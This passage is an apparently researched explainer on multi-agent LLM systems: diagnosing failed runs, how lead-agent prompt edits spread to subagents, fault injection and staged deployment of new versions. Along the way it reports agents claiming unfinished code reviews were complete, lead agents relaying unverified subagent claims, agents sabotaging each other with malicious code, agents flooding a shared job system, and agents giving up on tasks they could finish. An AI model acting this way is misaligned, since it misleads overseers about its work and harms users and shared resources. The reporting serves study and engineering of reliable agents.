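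As with tasks drawn from complaints, some of the failed runs were just unlucky, and runs can also succeed by luck. When Huang and colleagues restarted successful Magentic-One runs from the point of a local error without correcting it, only 36.7% succeeded again. In a system that solved math problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged and 49.4% when replayed with a correction, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Corrections also made no clear difference in the two systems that did web research, so a method that works on short questions may not carry over to teams like Anthropic's.

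A repair can also work in one setting and fail in another. Adding a lead agent did not help with the group orders, but it helped teams of every size share a computing budget. There, the main problem seemed to be that nobody took responsibility for setting priorities. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

The most noticeable misbehavior is not necessarily the cause either. In the group orders, agents overrode another user's request in 65 to 77% of runs, depending on the model, and more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained an invented claim about a person. Both are problems in themselves, but Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that they explained the poor results. At the clinic, in 57% of the urgent cases that Opus 5 teams missed when information arrived in pieces, the agent that took the last action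 already had all the facts about how urgent the case was, so poor communication was probably not the cause of those misses. Instructions that included a strict rule to book a same-day visit raised the success rate across all cases from 70.5% to 95.3%.

### Failures without a single decisive step

Everything so far assumes that a failed run has a decisive step, but many may not have one. Suppose that, in addition to the error in B's brief, subagent C in the drug-company run misread millions as billions, so that its company appeared to spend the most. Correcting only one of these errors would still leave the answer wrong, so neither is decisive by the formula.

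Wang, Wang and colleagues allow for joint errors by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That works when each error makes the result somewhat worse, but here correcting either error alone doesn't reduce the failure at all. An engineer would have to replay the run with neither error corrected, with each corrected alone, and with both corrected. Four replays are manageable, but ten suspect steps form 45 pairs. The result also depends on what the replay keeps fixed. If C repeats its search, it may avoid its mistake by chance, and B's brief will then look like the only cause.

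Such cases probably occur in practice. In Canale and Soulis's test, there were 5 failures, out of 62, that none of the 13 models repaired with one action. Some of these may have needed two corrections, or a single good correction may have existed that no model found.

When a run fails because the agent stopped too early, there is no harmful action to point to. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs of customer service agents and found an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up or handed the task to a person while it could still have finished. For those runs, the benchmark's label marks the moment of giving up by convention. A single correction might still repair more than 11% of failures, because making the agent continue might have been enough. When the models in Canale and Soulis's test chose to correct the final step, 90%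 of the continuations succeeded, mostly in runs that were missing one final action.

The task can also be at fault. If a user asks for the "largest" drug company and the grader accepts only the one with the highest revenue, an agent that ranks companies by market value has made no obvious mistake. Adding the word "revenue" to a brief and replaying the run can produce the expected answer, but that would only hide the ambiguity. As with the broken test tasks described earlier, an engineer should check the request, the system's instructions and the grader before looking for an agent's mistake.

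The objection is therefore right about labels. A benchmark that requires exactly one step for every failure will sometimes mark a good diagnosis wrong, and an operator who ranks agents by how often they are blamed may be measuring the convention for assigning blame. The objection is much weaker against replay, which tests only whether a particular change makes success more likely from a particular point. Finding that no single correction helped is then useful, because the engineer can go on to test combinations or look outside the run.

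After confirming the decisive step, the engineer still has to keep the error from recurring. Nobody can add the missing year to every future brief by hand, so the engineer has to change the lead agent's prompt. A replay that corrected one brief cannot show what else the new prompt will do.

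## Why a small change to the lead agent's prompt can alter the whole team

To keep the drug-company error from coming back, an engineer might add one sentence to the lead agent's prompt: "Every brief must name the year that its figures should cover." That would probably fix the answers to questions about research budgets, but the lead agent uses the same prompt for every request. When a user asks who founded the three companies, the lead agent may now ask for "the founders in 2025", and a subagent may return the current executives. When a user asks how research spending changed over ten years, the lead agent may start ten subagents, one per year, instead of three, one per company.

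In 2025 Anthropic warned that small changes to the lead agent can "unpredictably change how subagents behave". Its early agents started 50 subagents for a simple question and distracted each other with too many updates. These cases show how badly a team can behave under an unsuitable prompt, but Anthropic's account includes no experiment measuring how much any particular edit changed the team's behavior.

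### How an edit reaches the subagents

A sentence added to the lead agent's prompt influences how it divides the job: how many subagents to start, where one subagent's part ends and the next one's begins, and which tools and sources each should use. The lead agent writes these choices into briefs, and the subagents act on the briefs without receiving the new sentence. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, each subagent returns only a final message. The lead agent reads those messages with the new sentence still in its prompt and decides whether to start another round.

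For the ten-year question, each of the ten subagents now has to open annual reports from all three companies. Companies sometimes restate old figures in later reports, so the subagent for 2019 may use one definition of research spending and the subagent for 2020 another. The lead agent sees a jump between the two years and starts a second round of two subagents to explain it, although the new sentence in the prompt mentions neither restated figures nor a second round. Under the old prompt, each company's subagent would probably have taken all ten figures from the same few tables.

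An edit can also come from someone other than the operator. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites a July 2026 bug report about Claude Code. According to the report, version 2.1.219 added a line to the prompt for Claude Opus 5 alone, telling it not to call subagents unless the user asked for them. The line overrode delegation rules that users had written, and they were not notified. An operator who logged only their own prompt would have had no record of the line.

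Text in the prompt can change the team's behavior even if it isn't an instruction. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) changed only the model name that a lead agent saw next to a subagent. Swapping the names raised the rate at which lead agents adopted a risky subagent's answers from 56.2% to 70.8%.

### How far the briefs limit the change

If the lead agent's prompt can affect the subagents only through their briefs, the briefs limit how much an edit to that prompt can change in the first round. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally states this condition for its research agents. Everything a subagent does depends only on its brief, because it cannot see the lead agent's history.

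Let B be everything the lead agent sends out in the first round, including the number of briefs, and let Y be what the subagents then do. The old prompt gives one probability distribution over B, and the new prompt gives another. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

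TV(Y under the old prompt, Y under the new prompt) ≤ TV(B under the old prompt, B under the new prompt)

If runs under the two prompts can be paired so that 70% of the pairs have identical briefs, the subagents have no reason to behave differently within those pairs. The prompt change can therefore shift the probability of any first-round outcome by at most 30 percentage points.

In the drug-company example, 12 of the 40 runs had a brief without the year, and 9 of those 12 gave a wrong answer, compared with 3 of the other 28. If the new sentence puts the year into every brief and has no other effect, the share of briefs with the year rises by 30 percentage points, from 70% to 100%, while the share of wrong answers falls by about 19 points, from 30% to about 11%.

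The limit does not depend on how many words the engineer changed. Replacing "may" with "must" in a rule about delegation could change the briefs in every run, and the limit would be 100%. A complete rewrite that leaves the briefs unchanged cannot affect the first round.

Also, the limit applies to probabilities, not costs. Suppose the lead agent normally starts three subagents, and after an edit it starts 50 in one run out of 100. The edit has changed only 1% of first rounds but raised the average number of subagents by 16%.

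In real systems, briefs are often not the only route to the subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without the CLAUDE.md files in which users keep standing instructions, so an edit to such a file may reach some subagents directly and others only through their briefs. An engineer using the inequality has to include these permission rules and files in B, along with the briefs.

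After the first round, the edited prompt also influences the lead agent's later decisions. Suppose that, given the same history, the edit shifts each decision by at most ε. After n decisions, the two distributions over whole runs can differ by at most:

1 − (1 − ε)^n

A small edit to the lead agent's prompt can change a large share of long runs, even if it rarely changes any single decision. For example, if the edit has a 5% chance of changing each decision, independently of the others, it will change at least one decision in about 40% of runs with ten decisions.

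It makes sense to compare the briefs first. If they have not changed but the subagents behave differently in the first round, either the edit affected the subagents in some other way or the difference is due to chance. The comparison also uses few tokens, because the engineer can stop each run once the lead agent has written its briefs. In the invented run with three missing names, writing the briefs used 4,300 of 126,800 tokens, so about 29 sets of briefs would use as many tokens as one full run.

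Comparing the exact wording of the briefs helps little because a lead agent rarely writes the same brief twice, even under the same prompt. The engineer has to compare features instead, such as the number of subagents, whether each brief names a year and how much the briefs overlap. But the inequality applies to those features only if they capture everything in the briefs that affects the subagents, and an unmeasured feature may have changed even when all the measured ones stayed the same.

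### From three subagents to five

Suppose an edit makes the lead agent divide a job among five subagents instead of three, and the answer needs every part. Each subagent succeeds 95% of the time. The effect on the whole run depends on whether the subagents fail separately or together:

| How subagents fail | All three succeed | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 86% | 77% |
| Partly from a shared cause | 91% | 87% |
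| Always together | 95% | 95% |

The first row is 0.95³ and 0.95⁵. In the second row, a search engine outage stops every subagent in 3% of runs, and each subagent otherwise fails on its own about 2.1% of the time, so each still succeeds 95% of the time. In the last row, the subagents all succeed or fail together, so adding two more doesn't change the chance that all succeed.

When subagents fail independently, most failed runs are missing one of the five parts, but when they all fail together, the user gets nothing. Shared failures also make duplicate work useless as a check. If two subagents research the same question and each fails in 5% of runs, both fail in 0.25% of runs when their failures are independent and in 5% when they always fail together.

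A mistake in a lead agent's prompt can cause errors across the whole team. If the lead agent writes the wrong year in one brief, one figure is wrong, but if its prompt contains an example with the wrong year, the error may end up in every brief. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much worse a shared error is. They built teams from three Qwen models, organized each in six ways, and gave them questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When they planted a factual error in the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

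The team's organization also mattered. For one of the models, a shared error lowered accuracy from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked through rounds of feedback.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict such effects from the behavior of single agents. They compared each agent's input and output with and without the error, and fitted a matrix that converts a change in the input into a change in the output. Multiplying the matrices along the paths between agents predicts the change in the final answer. The predictions put the test conditions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a single matrix fitted from the planted error directly to the answer. The predicted size of the change was hardly more accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 instead of 0.25 to 0.26. A model like this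 might help an engineer decide which agent to check first after an edit, but it would not give a reliable estimate of the damage. The experiment used planted errors, and nobody has shown that the matrices also predict the effect of a new prompt.

### Separating the briefs from the runs

When an engineer tests a prompt edit, the results vary randomly because the lead agent writes different briefs each time and the subagents act differently on the same briefs. To separate these two sources of variation, the engineer has the lead agent write several sets of briefs under each version of the prompt, then runs the team several times from each set.

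Let σ_B² be the variance in scores due to the briefs and σ_R² the variance among runs that start from the same briefs. With m sets of briefs and r runs of each, the variance of a version's average score is:

σ_B² / m + σ_R² / (m × r)

As with Miller's tasks and trials, more runs per set reduce only the second term. Suppose scores go from 0 to 100, σ_B² is 64 and σ_R² is 144. Fifty runs can then give quite different precision:

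| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 5 sets of briefs, 10 runs each | 4.0 points |
| 10 sets, 5 runs each | 3.0 points |
| 25 sets, 2 runs each | 2.3 points |
| 50 sets, 1 run each | 2.0 points |

The last design is the most precise, but it cannot separate the two variances because it never uses the same briefs twice. Running each set of briefs twice is enough to separate them. The average variance within the pairs estimates σ_R², here 144. The variance of the 25 pair averages estimates σ_B² + σ_R²/2, here 136. Subtracting half of 144, or 72, leaves 64 for the briefs, about 31% of the total variance of 208.

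The engineer can use that share to decide where to work. If most of the variance comes from the briefs, the lead agent's prompt needs clearer rules for dividing the job, but if most of it arises after the briefs, the subagents' prompts and tools are a better place to look. All of this applies to one request, and a real test needs many, for the reasons given in the section on repeated trials. The test should also compare repeated runs of the old prompt, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs diverge even without an edit.

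The engineer can also separate the edit's effect on the first briefs from its effect on later decisions. In one set of runs, the subagents start with stored briefs from the new prompt, and the lead agent reads their results under the old prompt. In another set, the subagents start with briefs from the old prompt, and the lead agent reads their results under the new one. If the new briefs alone produce nearly all of the change in the success rate, the edit works mainly through the first briefs.

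If an engineer changes the system prompt partway through a run, Anthropic's servers can reject a request that sends back the model's earlier reasoning, according to the company's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. The engineer can put the changed instruction in the newest turn instead, but that is a slightly different test because the lead agent reads the instruction in a different place.

### Injecting faults on purpose

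Fault injection is an older way to study how small disturbances spread. Engineers introduce a known fault at one point in a working system and compare the result with normal runs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for agent teams. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool call time out, or replace the model's answer with a malformed one. It marks the fault in the trace so that an engineer can compare the faulty run with a normal one.

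Researchers delayed either one model call or one message by a second and measured how much longer the whole run took. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition. In a simple system with one planner and one coder, the run took an average of 1.05 seconds longer after the delayed model call and 1.3 seconds longer after the delayed message. In ChatDev, where several agents discuss the design, code and tests, the run took an average of 48 and 59 seconds longer, respectively.

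These last figures are weaker evidence of a cascade than they look. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs must have raised the averages. A ChatDev run involves many model calls, and two normal runs of the same task could easily differ by a minute. The paper does not report how much the fault-free runs varied, so readers cannot tell how much of the 48 seconds came from the delay.

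Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 executions of 100 tasks for *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaging or removing messages at different stages. Some messages arrived readable but lacked required information. Of the failures these messages caused, 76.2% were silent, meaning that the system continued without any immediate sign of trouble. In one case, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. When the final evidence message never arrived or missed its deadline, none of the failures was silent. An edit to the lead agent's prompt that makes its briefs slightly incomplete may therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that stops a subagent from starting.

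The damage depended on whether the agents could get the lost information elsewhere. In one group of website administration tasks, the researchers removed the result of an agent's tool call. In 82 of 110 runs, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no other table all failed. Similarly, a subagent whose brief omits the year may recover if it can still see the user's question, but not if it has only the brief.

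### Controlled edits to a prompt

Smyth and colleagues tested an instruction about delegation by asking coding agents to review sets of files, such as a payments program before its release. The prompt had two versions that differed only in this instruction. One required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and the other required it to do everything itself. Six models each did five reviews 20 times under each version, for a total of 1,200 runs. A file counted as covered if any agent saw at least one line that appeared only in that file.

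For both the Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents increased the share of reviews that covered every file, although the gain was not clear for GPT-5.6 Terra. The final reports did not disclose gaps more reliably. Teams that still missed files claimed that their review was complete in 50.3% of cases. Including reports that didn't mention the missed files, between 83% and 100% were misleading, depending on the model. The Claude models' incomplete reviews were misleading more often with subagents than without.

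That increase does not prove that delegation makes a model less honest, because the subagents changed which reviews remained incomplete, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. A real effect could arise because a lead agent that sees only its subagents' final messages may pass on a false claim that they read everything. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. An operator who added this instruction and measured only coverage would see a clear improvement and miss the problem with the reports.

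Detailed advice on delegation may improve performance more than the ability to delegate does. Lan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from the BrowseComp search test. It scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a delegation tool that was only briefly described, and 57.7% with full instructions on when to delegate, how to write a brief and how subagents should report. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the 10-point gain over working without subagents is barely significant, and the 7.7-point gain over the brief description is not significant. A paired analysis might give stronger evidence.

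The same instructions had no effect on another model, Tongyi DeepResearch, which never started a subagent. Its developers had not trained it to delegate. Models also differ widely in how much they delegate when they have the choice. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12 to 13%. An engineer therefore cannot predict the effect of a prompt edit from its text alone, because the effect also depends on the model.

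Even a rewording with the same meaning can change an agent's behavior. In a pilot for *Read and Ignore* (2026), a Qwen model was free to choose what to do in a simulated education service. It stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and this was one of the most extreme results, but the gap between the two rewordings is very unlikely to be chance. In *KairosAgent* (2026), by contrast, rewording a forecasting agent's rules for using tools changed its accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points.

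Both tests used single agents. A likely reason for the difference is that the forecasting agent had a narrow task with right answers, while the other agent had to decide what its task was. A lead agent that decides how to divide an open-ended question is more like the second agent.

### The swarm that ignored its organization chart

The best evidence against a strong version of Anthropic's warning comes from its own experiments, published in August 2026, in which swarms of Claude agents each built a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Every agent had its own virtual machine and could use a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic tried three organizing prompts. In the first, it just told the agents to form teams. In the second, it specified the teams, such as core programming and play testing. In the third, it appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments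 from that agent.

These edits are much larger than one sentence about years, but they "did not make much difference". All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were nearly impossible to understand.

The model generation mattered much more. In swarms of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on each other's files and still got their changes accepted.

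This shows that a large edit can have a small effect, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality because it sets only a maximum. It is weaker evidence that organizing prompts don't matter. When every game is bad, testing the games' quality cannot distinguish a better organization from a worse one. The published charts of accepted changes average the three prompts, so they do not show whether the prompts affected coordination. The agents were also mostly peers that could read a forum and change their plans for 12 hours, whereas a research subagent may have only its brief and a few minutes.

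Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite: changing how the agents were connected rescued 19.3 to 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5%. But their successful arrangement included a second path that carried an undamaged copy of the evidence past the fault, and no model could have recovered information that never reached it. The organizing prompts in Anthropic's experiment changed what the agents were supposed to do but gave them no new source of information. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a prompt edit matters most when it changes what information each agent receives.

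Anthropic's experiments also help explain why agents fail together. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents that could communicate each had to create something impressive. Over half chose to build a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

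Similar agents with similar contexts tend to make similar choices, and a fault in the shared part of their briefs is likely to affect all the subagents in much the same way. Calculations that assume independent failures can therefore be badly wrong. This similarity can also limit what a team finds. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), parallel subagents made seven effective improvements in 50 rounds, while a team whose agents discussed their plans first made three, but the parallel subagents' changes varied little.

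Agents given the same prompt can do different work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum for coordination. Agents running Mythos Preview built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaws. They found 266 flaws, while separate agents with assigned parts of the code found 21. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. The two methods found about the same number of flaws per token in the areas both could search. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, so the methods complemented each other.

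### Writing prompts that limit the spread

Anthropic's engineers recommended that a lead agent's prompt set out the division of labor, the approach to the problem and the effort budget, and that it rely more on good heuristics than on rigid rules. The engineer's sentence about years is a rigid rule. A better version would be: "If the answer depends on a period, name the period in every brief." This should still fix the drug-company question without giving the lead agent a reason to add a year to a question about founders.

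Besides the objective, output format, sources, tools and limits described earlier, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief state the criteria for success and when to stop and report uncertainty. Lan and colleagues also include why the task matters, what the lead agent already knows, and what it has tried or ruled out. They found that without this background, subagents tend to search aimlessly or repeat finished work.

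A brief for subagent B in the drug-company run could read: "Find this company's total research spending for its 2025 financial year, in US dollars. Use its annual report or an official filing. Other agents are covering the two competitors. Return the amount, the period it covers and the page. If the 2025 report is not available after ten tool calls, report that instead of using an older one." Asking for the period gives the lead agent another chance to catch a figure from the wrong year, even if the subagent doesn't follow the rest of the brief.

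More detailed briefs are not always safer, because the lead agent may repeat the same mistaken assumption in all of them. A partial remedy is to give a second subagent the original question without the lead agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends such a fresh context when unbiased analysis matters. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, an independent check reduced the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 34.9%.

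The division of labor should specify what each agent may change. *MS-Eval* (2026) gives a good example, in which subagents survey research papers. Two subagents first inspect the method and the available papers but may not edit anything. Five more then read one paper each and return short records. Finally, one subagent edits the spreadsheet and another edits the slides. Each wave starts from the results of the previous one, and no two agents write to the same file.

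Conflicting assignments can cause much worse trouble than duplicated searches. Anthropic assigned three agents to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work with increasingly aggressive malicious code. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A simple precaution is to tell each agent who else is at work and instruct it to stop and ask if their goals conflict, although Anthropic did not test this in the experiment.

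Dividing information among agents can itself lead a team to the wrong answer. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four agents had favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17 to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Briefing each subagent to report anything that contradicts the expected answer, as well as the answer itself, can reduce this risk.

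Effort budgets need limits at two levels. In its 2025 prompt, Anthropic suggested 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, or 20 to 60 calls in total. If an edit makes the lead agent treat simple questions as comparisons, the number of calls per question can rise from as few as 3 to as many as 60. A cap on the number of subagents, enforced by the software, keeps the rare extreme run from becoming very expensive.

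Budgets for individual agents do not protect a resource that the agents share. When Anthropic's agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Only a limit on the whole team would have prevented this flood.

Using fewer subagents also leaves fewer places for an edit to cause trouble. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that in several companies' systems a single agent that loaded specialized instructions as needed often gave better results than a team, at a lower cost. One company with a dozen specialist subagents struggled to keep a consistent tone with customers. The article still recommends subagents for parallel work, for jobs that overload one context window, and for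 cases where a single agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions.

A prompt that limits the spread with one model may not do so with the next. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes starts more subagents than a job needs, and advises developers to review instructions they wrote for earlier models. It also recommends retesting the effort setting, because the same setting can produce a different amount of thinking in a new model. Low effort suits fast subagents with well-specified tasks, but it makes Fable 5.2 more likely to stop before the work is done. An operator who changes the model therefore has to compare the briefs again, even if the prompt stays the same.

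## Releasing a change while agents are running

An engineer who rewrites the lead agent's prompt has to release it while runs are in progress. If 10,000 runs start each day and each lasts two hours on average, about 830 are in progress at any moment. Some lead agents are still planning, while others are waiting for subagents or merging results. Unlike a web server that answers each request within a second, an agent team has no gap between requests in which to switch to new code. Anthropic therefore had to assume that an update to Research could reach an agent at any point in its work.

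Before each step, the software sends the model the history of the run together with the current instructions and tool descriptions, so after an update the model interprets an old history under new instructions. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks payments for fraud. A tool gives a suspicious payment a risk score of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the model reads the score, an update changes the scale to 0 to 100. The model sees an 8 next to a description of the new scale, treats the payment as nearly risk-free and lets it through, without causing a crash or an error in the log.

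Other updates stop a run completely. Jones (2026) built a small research agent with simulated model calls for *Safe deployments with Temporal Worker Versioning on Kubernetes*. The agent ran on Temporal, software that records each step of a long job so the job can resume after an interruption. While the agent waited for a go-ahead after three research steps, Jones released a version that checked the facts after every step. When the agent resumed, Temporal compared the new code with the recorded steps, found a fact check where the record had the second research step, and stopped the run with an error. With real model calls, going back to a point before the mismatch would have meant paying for the research again.

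Jones's failure was at least visible. A check like Temporal's compares the order of the steps, so it would probably miss the fraud agent's problem, where only the description of a tool changed.

### What belongs to a version

A version of an agent team is a fixed combination of its prompts, model, tools and code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, adds permissions and approval policies to this list. Leaving these out can weaken human oversight because, as van Dongen and Guardiani point out, the system may treat an approval given under one policy as an approval under another.

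The lead agent and its subagents have to belong to the same version, even if they run as separate programs. Suppose the old lead agent checks the year of every figure, and a new version gives that job to the subagents. If the lead agent starts a second round of subagents after the update, the two versions can mix:

| Lead agent | Subagents | Who checks the year |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The lead agent |
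| New | New | The subagents |
| Old | New | Both |
| New | Old | Nobody |

In the last case, the drug-company error can return even though each version works well on its own. To prevent this, the lead agent's software can pass each subagent a version identifier along with the trace identifier, and the subagent can start in that version.

Feature flags, which turn a piece of code on or off for some users, make versions harder to define because ten flags allow 1,024 combinations. When OpenAI's engineers investigated complaints about the coding agent Codex in October 2025, they removed more than 60 flags to narrow the search, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

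The operator may not fully control the model either. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model's identifier but warns that a provider may still change a cloud model without notice.

### Rainbow deployment and its alternatives

Anthropic updates Research by rainbow deployment, which keeps the old and new versions running together while work gradually shifts to the new one. Van Dongen and Guardiani recommend a form in which each run stays on the version it started on, even after a retry or a long wait.

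| Method | Runs in progress | Who is exposed to a bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing everything at once | Stop, or continue under new instructions | Everyone |
| Fixed small test group | Keep the old version until the general release | The group, then everyone |
| Rainbow deployment | Finish on the version they started on | A share that the operator can raise or lower |

With a fixed test group, the operator can tell members what has changed, ask for their opinions and compare their results before and after the change. But the group may not represent other users. If it consists of employees who mostly ask short questions, other users will be the first to encounter a fault that appears only after three hours of work. The operator also still has to deal with runs that are in progress at the general release. To do so, the operator can give the test group the new version first and then use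 rainbow deployment for everyone else.

Temporal's *Worker Versioning* also describes blue-green deployment, which keeps two versions running. Agents may need more than two. If runs last up to 24 hours and engineers release an update every 8 hours, up to four versions can have unfinished work at once.

Running four versions costs more than running one, and the old versions still need security fixes. All the versions share databases and other services, so a change to a shared service can break runs on every version. The software company LiveKit recommends adding new data fields in one release and removing the old fields only in a later release, so that the old and new versions can both work in the meantime.

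### Tests before the first live run

The engineer starts the release by running the regression suite on the complete new version. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) requires the full suite for a new model as well as for a change to the prompt.

The next step is to try the new version on copies of live requests while users receive the old version's answers. In the new version, any tool that could send an email or change a record only logs what it would have done. Both versions get each request at about the same time, so the engineer can compare them in pairs on current requests.

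Such a trial uses as many tokens as a real run, and its searches can use up a limit shared with the live agents. It also stops being realistic once the agent needs a response. If the agent would have emailed a supplier for a price, no reply comes, so the engineer can't see what the agent would have done with the answer.

### The first 5% of live runs

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes starting each new version on 1 to 5% of traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5 to 10% for 24 to 48 hours. Whether that is long enough depends on how many runs the system handles.

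Suppose 5% of 10,000 daily runs, or 500, go to the new version. The old version succeeds 90% of the time and the new one only 85%. With groups of equal size, the sample-size formula from the section on repeated trials gives about 680 runs per version. Here the old version has 19 times as many runs, so the engineer knows its success rate much more precisely, and the new version needs fewer:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 19) / 0.05² ≈ 415

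At 500 runs a day, this takes about 20 hours. Other shares give these figures:

| Share on the new version | New-version runs needed | Time | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 403 | 4 days | 20 |
| 5% | 415 | 20 hours | 21 |
| 50% | 682 | 3 hours | 34 |

Sending a smaller share of runs to the new version barely reduces the number of people who get a bad result before a five-point fall shows up in the figures. It mainly helps with severe faults, by limiting how many runs fail while people react. If every run on the new version fails and engineers take an hour to stop it, about 21 runs fail at a 5% share, compared with about 417 at 100%.

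Two days may be far too short on a smaller system. If the system handles 1,000 runs a day and 5% of them use the new version, two days give 100 runs of that version. That is enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 78%, but not a fall to 85%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows whether each run succeeded. With the LLM judge from the earlier example, which passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, the five-point fall appears as a fall of about three points in the judge's pass rate. Detecting it takes about 970 new-version runs, or nearly two days.

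Early results can also be too favorable. If runs last up to six hours, the first ones to finish are the shortest, which are often the easiest. The engineer should compare runs that started in the same hour, after all of them have had time to finish.

How the system chooses the 5% also matters. If it chooses at random for each run, someone who starts 20 runs a day has a 64% chance of getting the new version at least once. Choosing by user keeps each person on one version, so a follow-up question goes to the same version as the original. But one person's runs tend to resemble each other, so 415 runs chosen this way provide less information than 415 independent runs.

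Limiting a new version to a small share of traffic may not be enough protection if the agent can act outside the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests also limiting the new version's permissions or the kinds of work it may do. The paper requires a stop condition and someone with the authority to stop the trial. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that LinkedIn instead tries new patterns in new, low-traffic workflows before extending them to established ones.

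### Hourly checks and early signals

An engineer who does not want to wait 20 hours may check the success rate every hour, but each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real change. Testing after each of 20 equal batches of runs, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, produces at least one false alarm in about 25% of releases that changed nothing. Lowering the significance threshold for each check from 0.05 to about 0.0075 restores the overall rate to 5%, but real drops then take more runs to detect. It is simpler to check hourly only for disasters, such as half of the runs failing, and to judge smaller differences once, after the planned 415 runs.

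Some measurements show a change sooner than the success rate does. The number of subagents is known as soon as the lead agent has written its briefs, without any grading. Suppose the old version starts four subagents on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the new version starts 4.5. Detecting that difference takes about 75 new-version runs, or less than four hours.

Tool errors, token use and the reasons agents stop are also useful. A rise in tool errors may mean that a new tool description misleads the agents, and if more agents stop at the output limit, their reports may be incomplete. The engineer should compare these figures with the old version's figures for the same hours, because a problem such as a search engine outage affects both versions.

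None of these signals shows that the new version is worse. For example, an edit that makes the lead agent divide jobs more finely should increase the number of subagents. It helps to write down the expected changes before the release. If an unexpected change appears, reading a few transcripts is a better first response than an automatic rollback.

### Wider release and retirement

If the new version does well, the operator can raise its share in stages, for example to 20%, 50% and 100%. Each stage can reveal faults that depend on load. If each of the new version's agents makes twice as many searches as before, they may stay within a search provider's limit at 5% but exceed it at 100%.

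When the new version receives all new work, the old one still has runs to finish. The operator can retire it when its last run ends, which may take a long time if an agent is waiting for someone's approval. For agents that run for weeks, Temporal recommends keeping each run on its version until it restarts with a fresh history, then moving it to the newest version. In an agent team, a good time to restart would be between rounds, when no subagents are working. The new lead agent could start from a summary of the plan and findings so far. It would lose any fact missing from the summary, so the original record should stay available.

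In an emergency, such as when the old version is making dangerous decisions, the operator may have to move runs sooner. Van Dongen and Guardiani recommend doing this as a deliberate operation that leaves a record.

### Resuming after a fault

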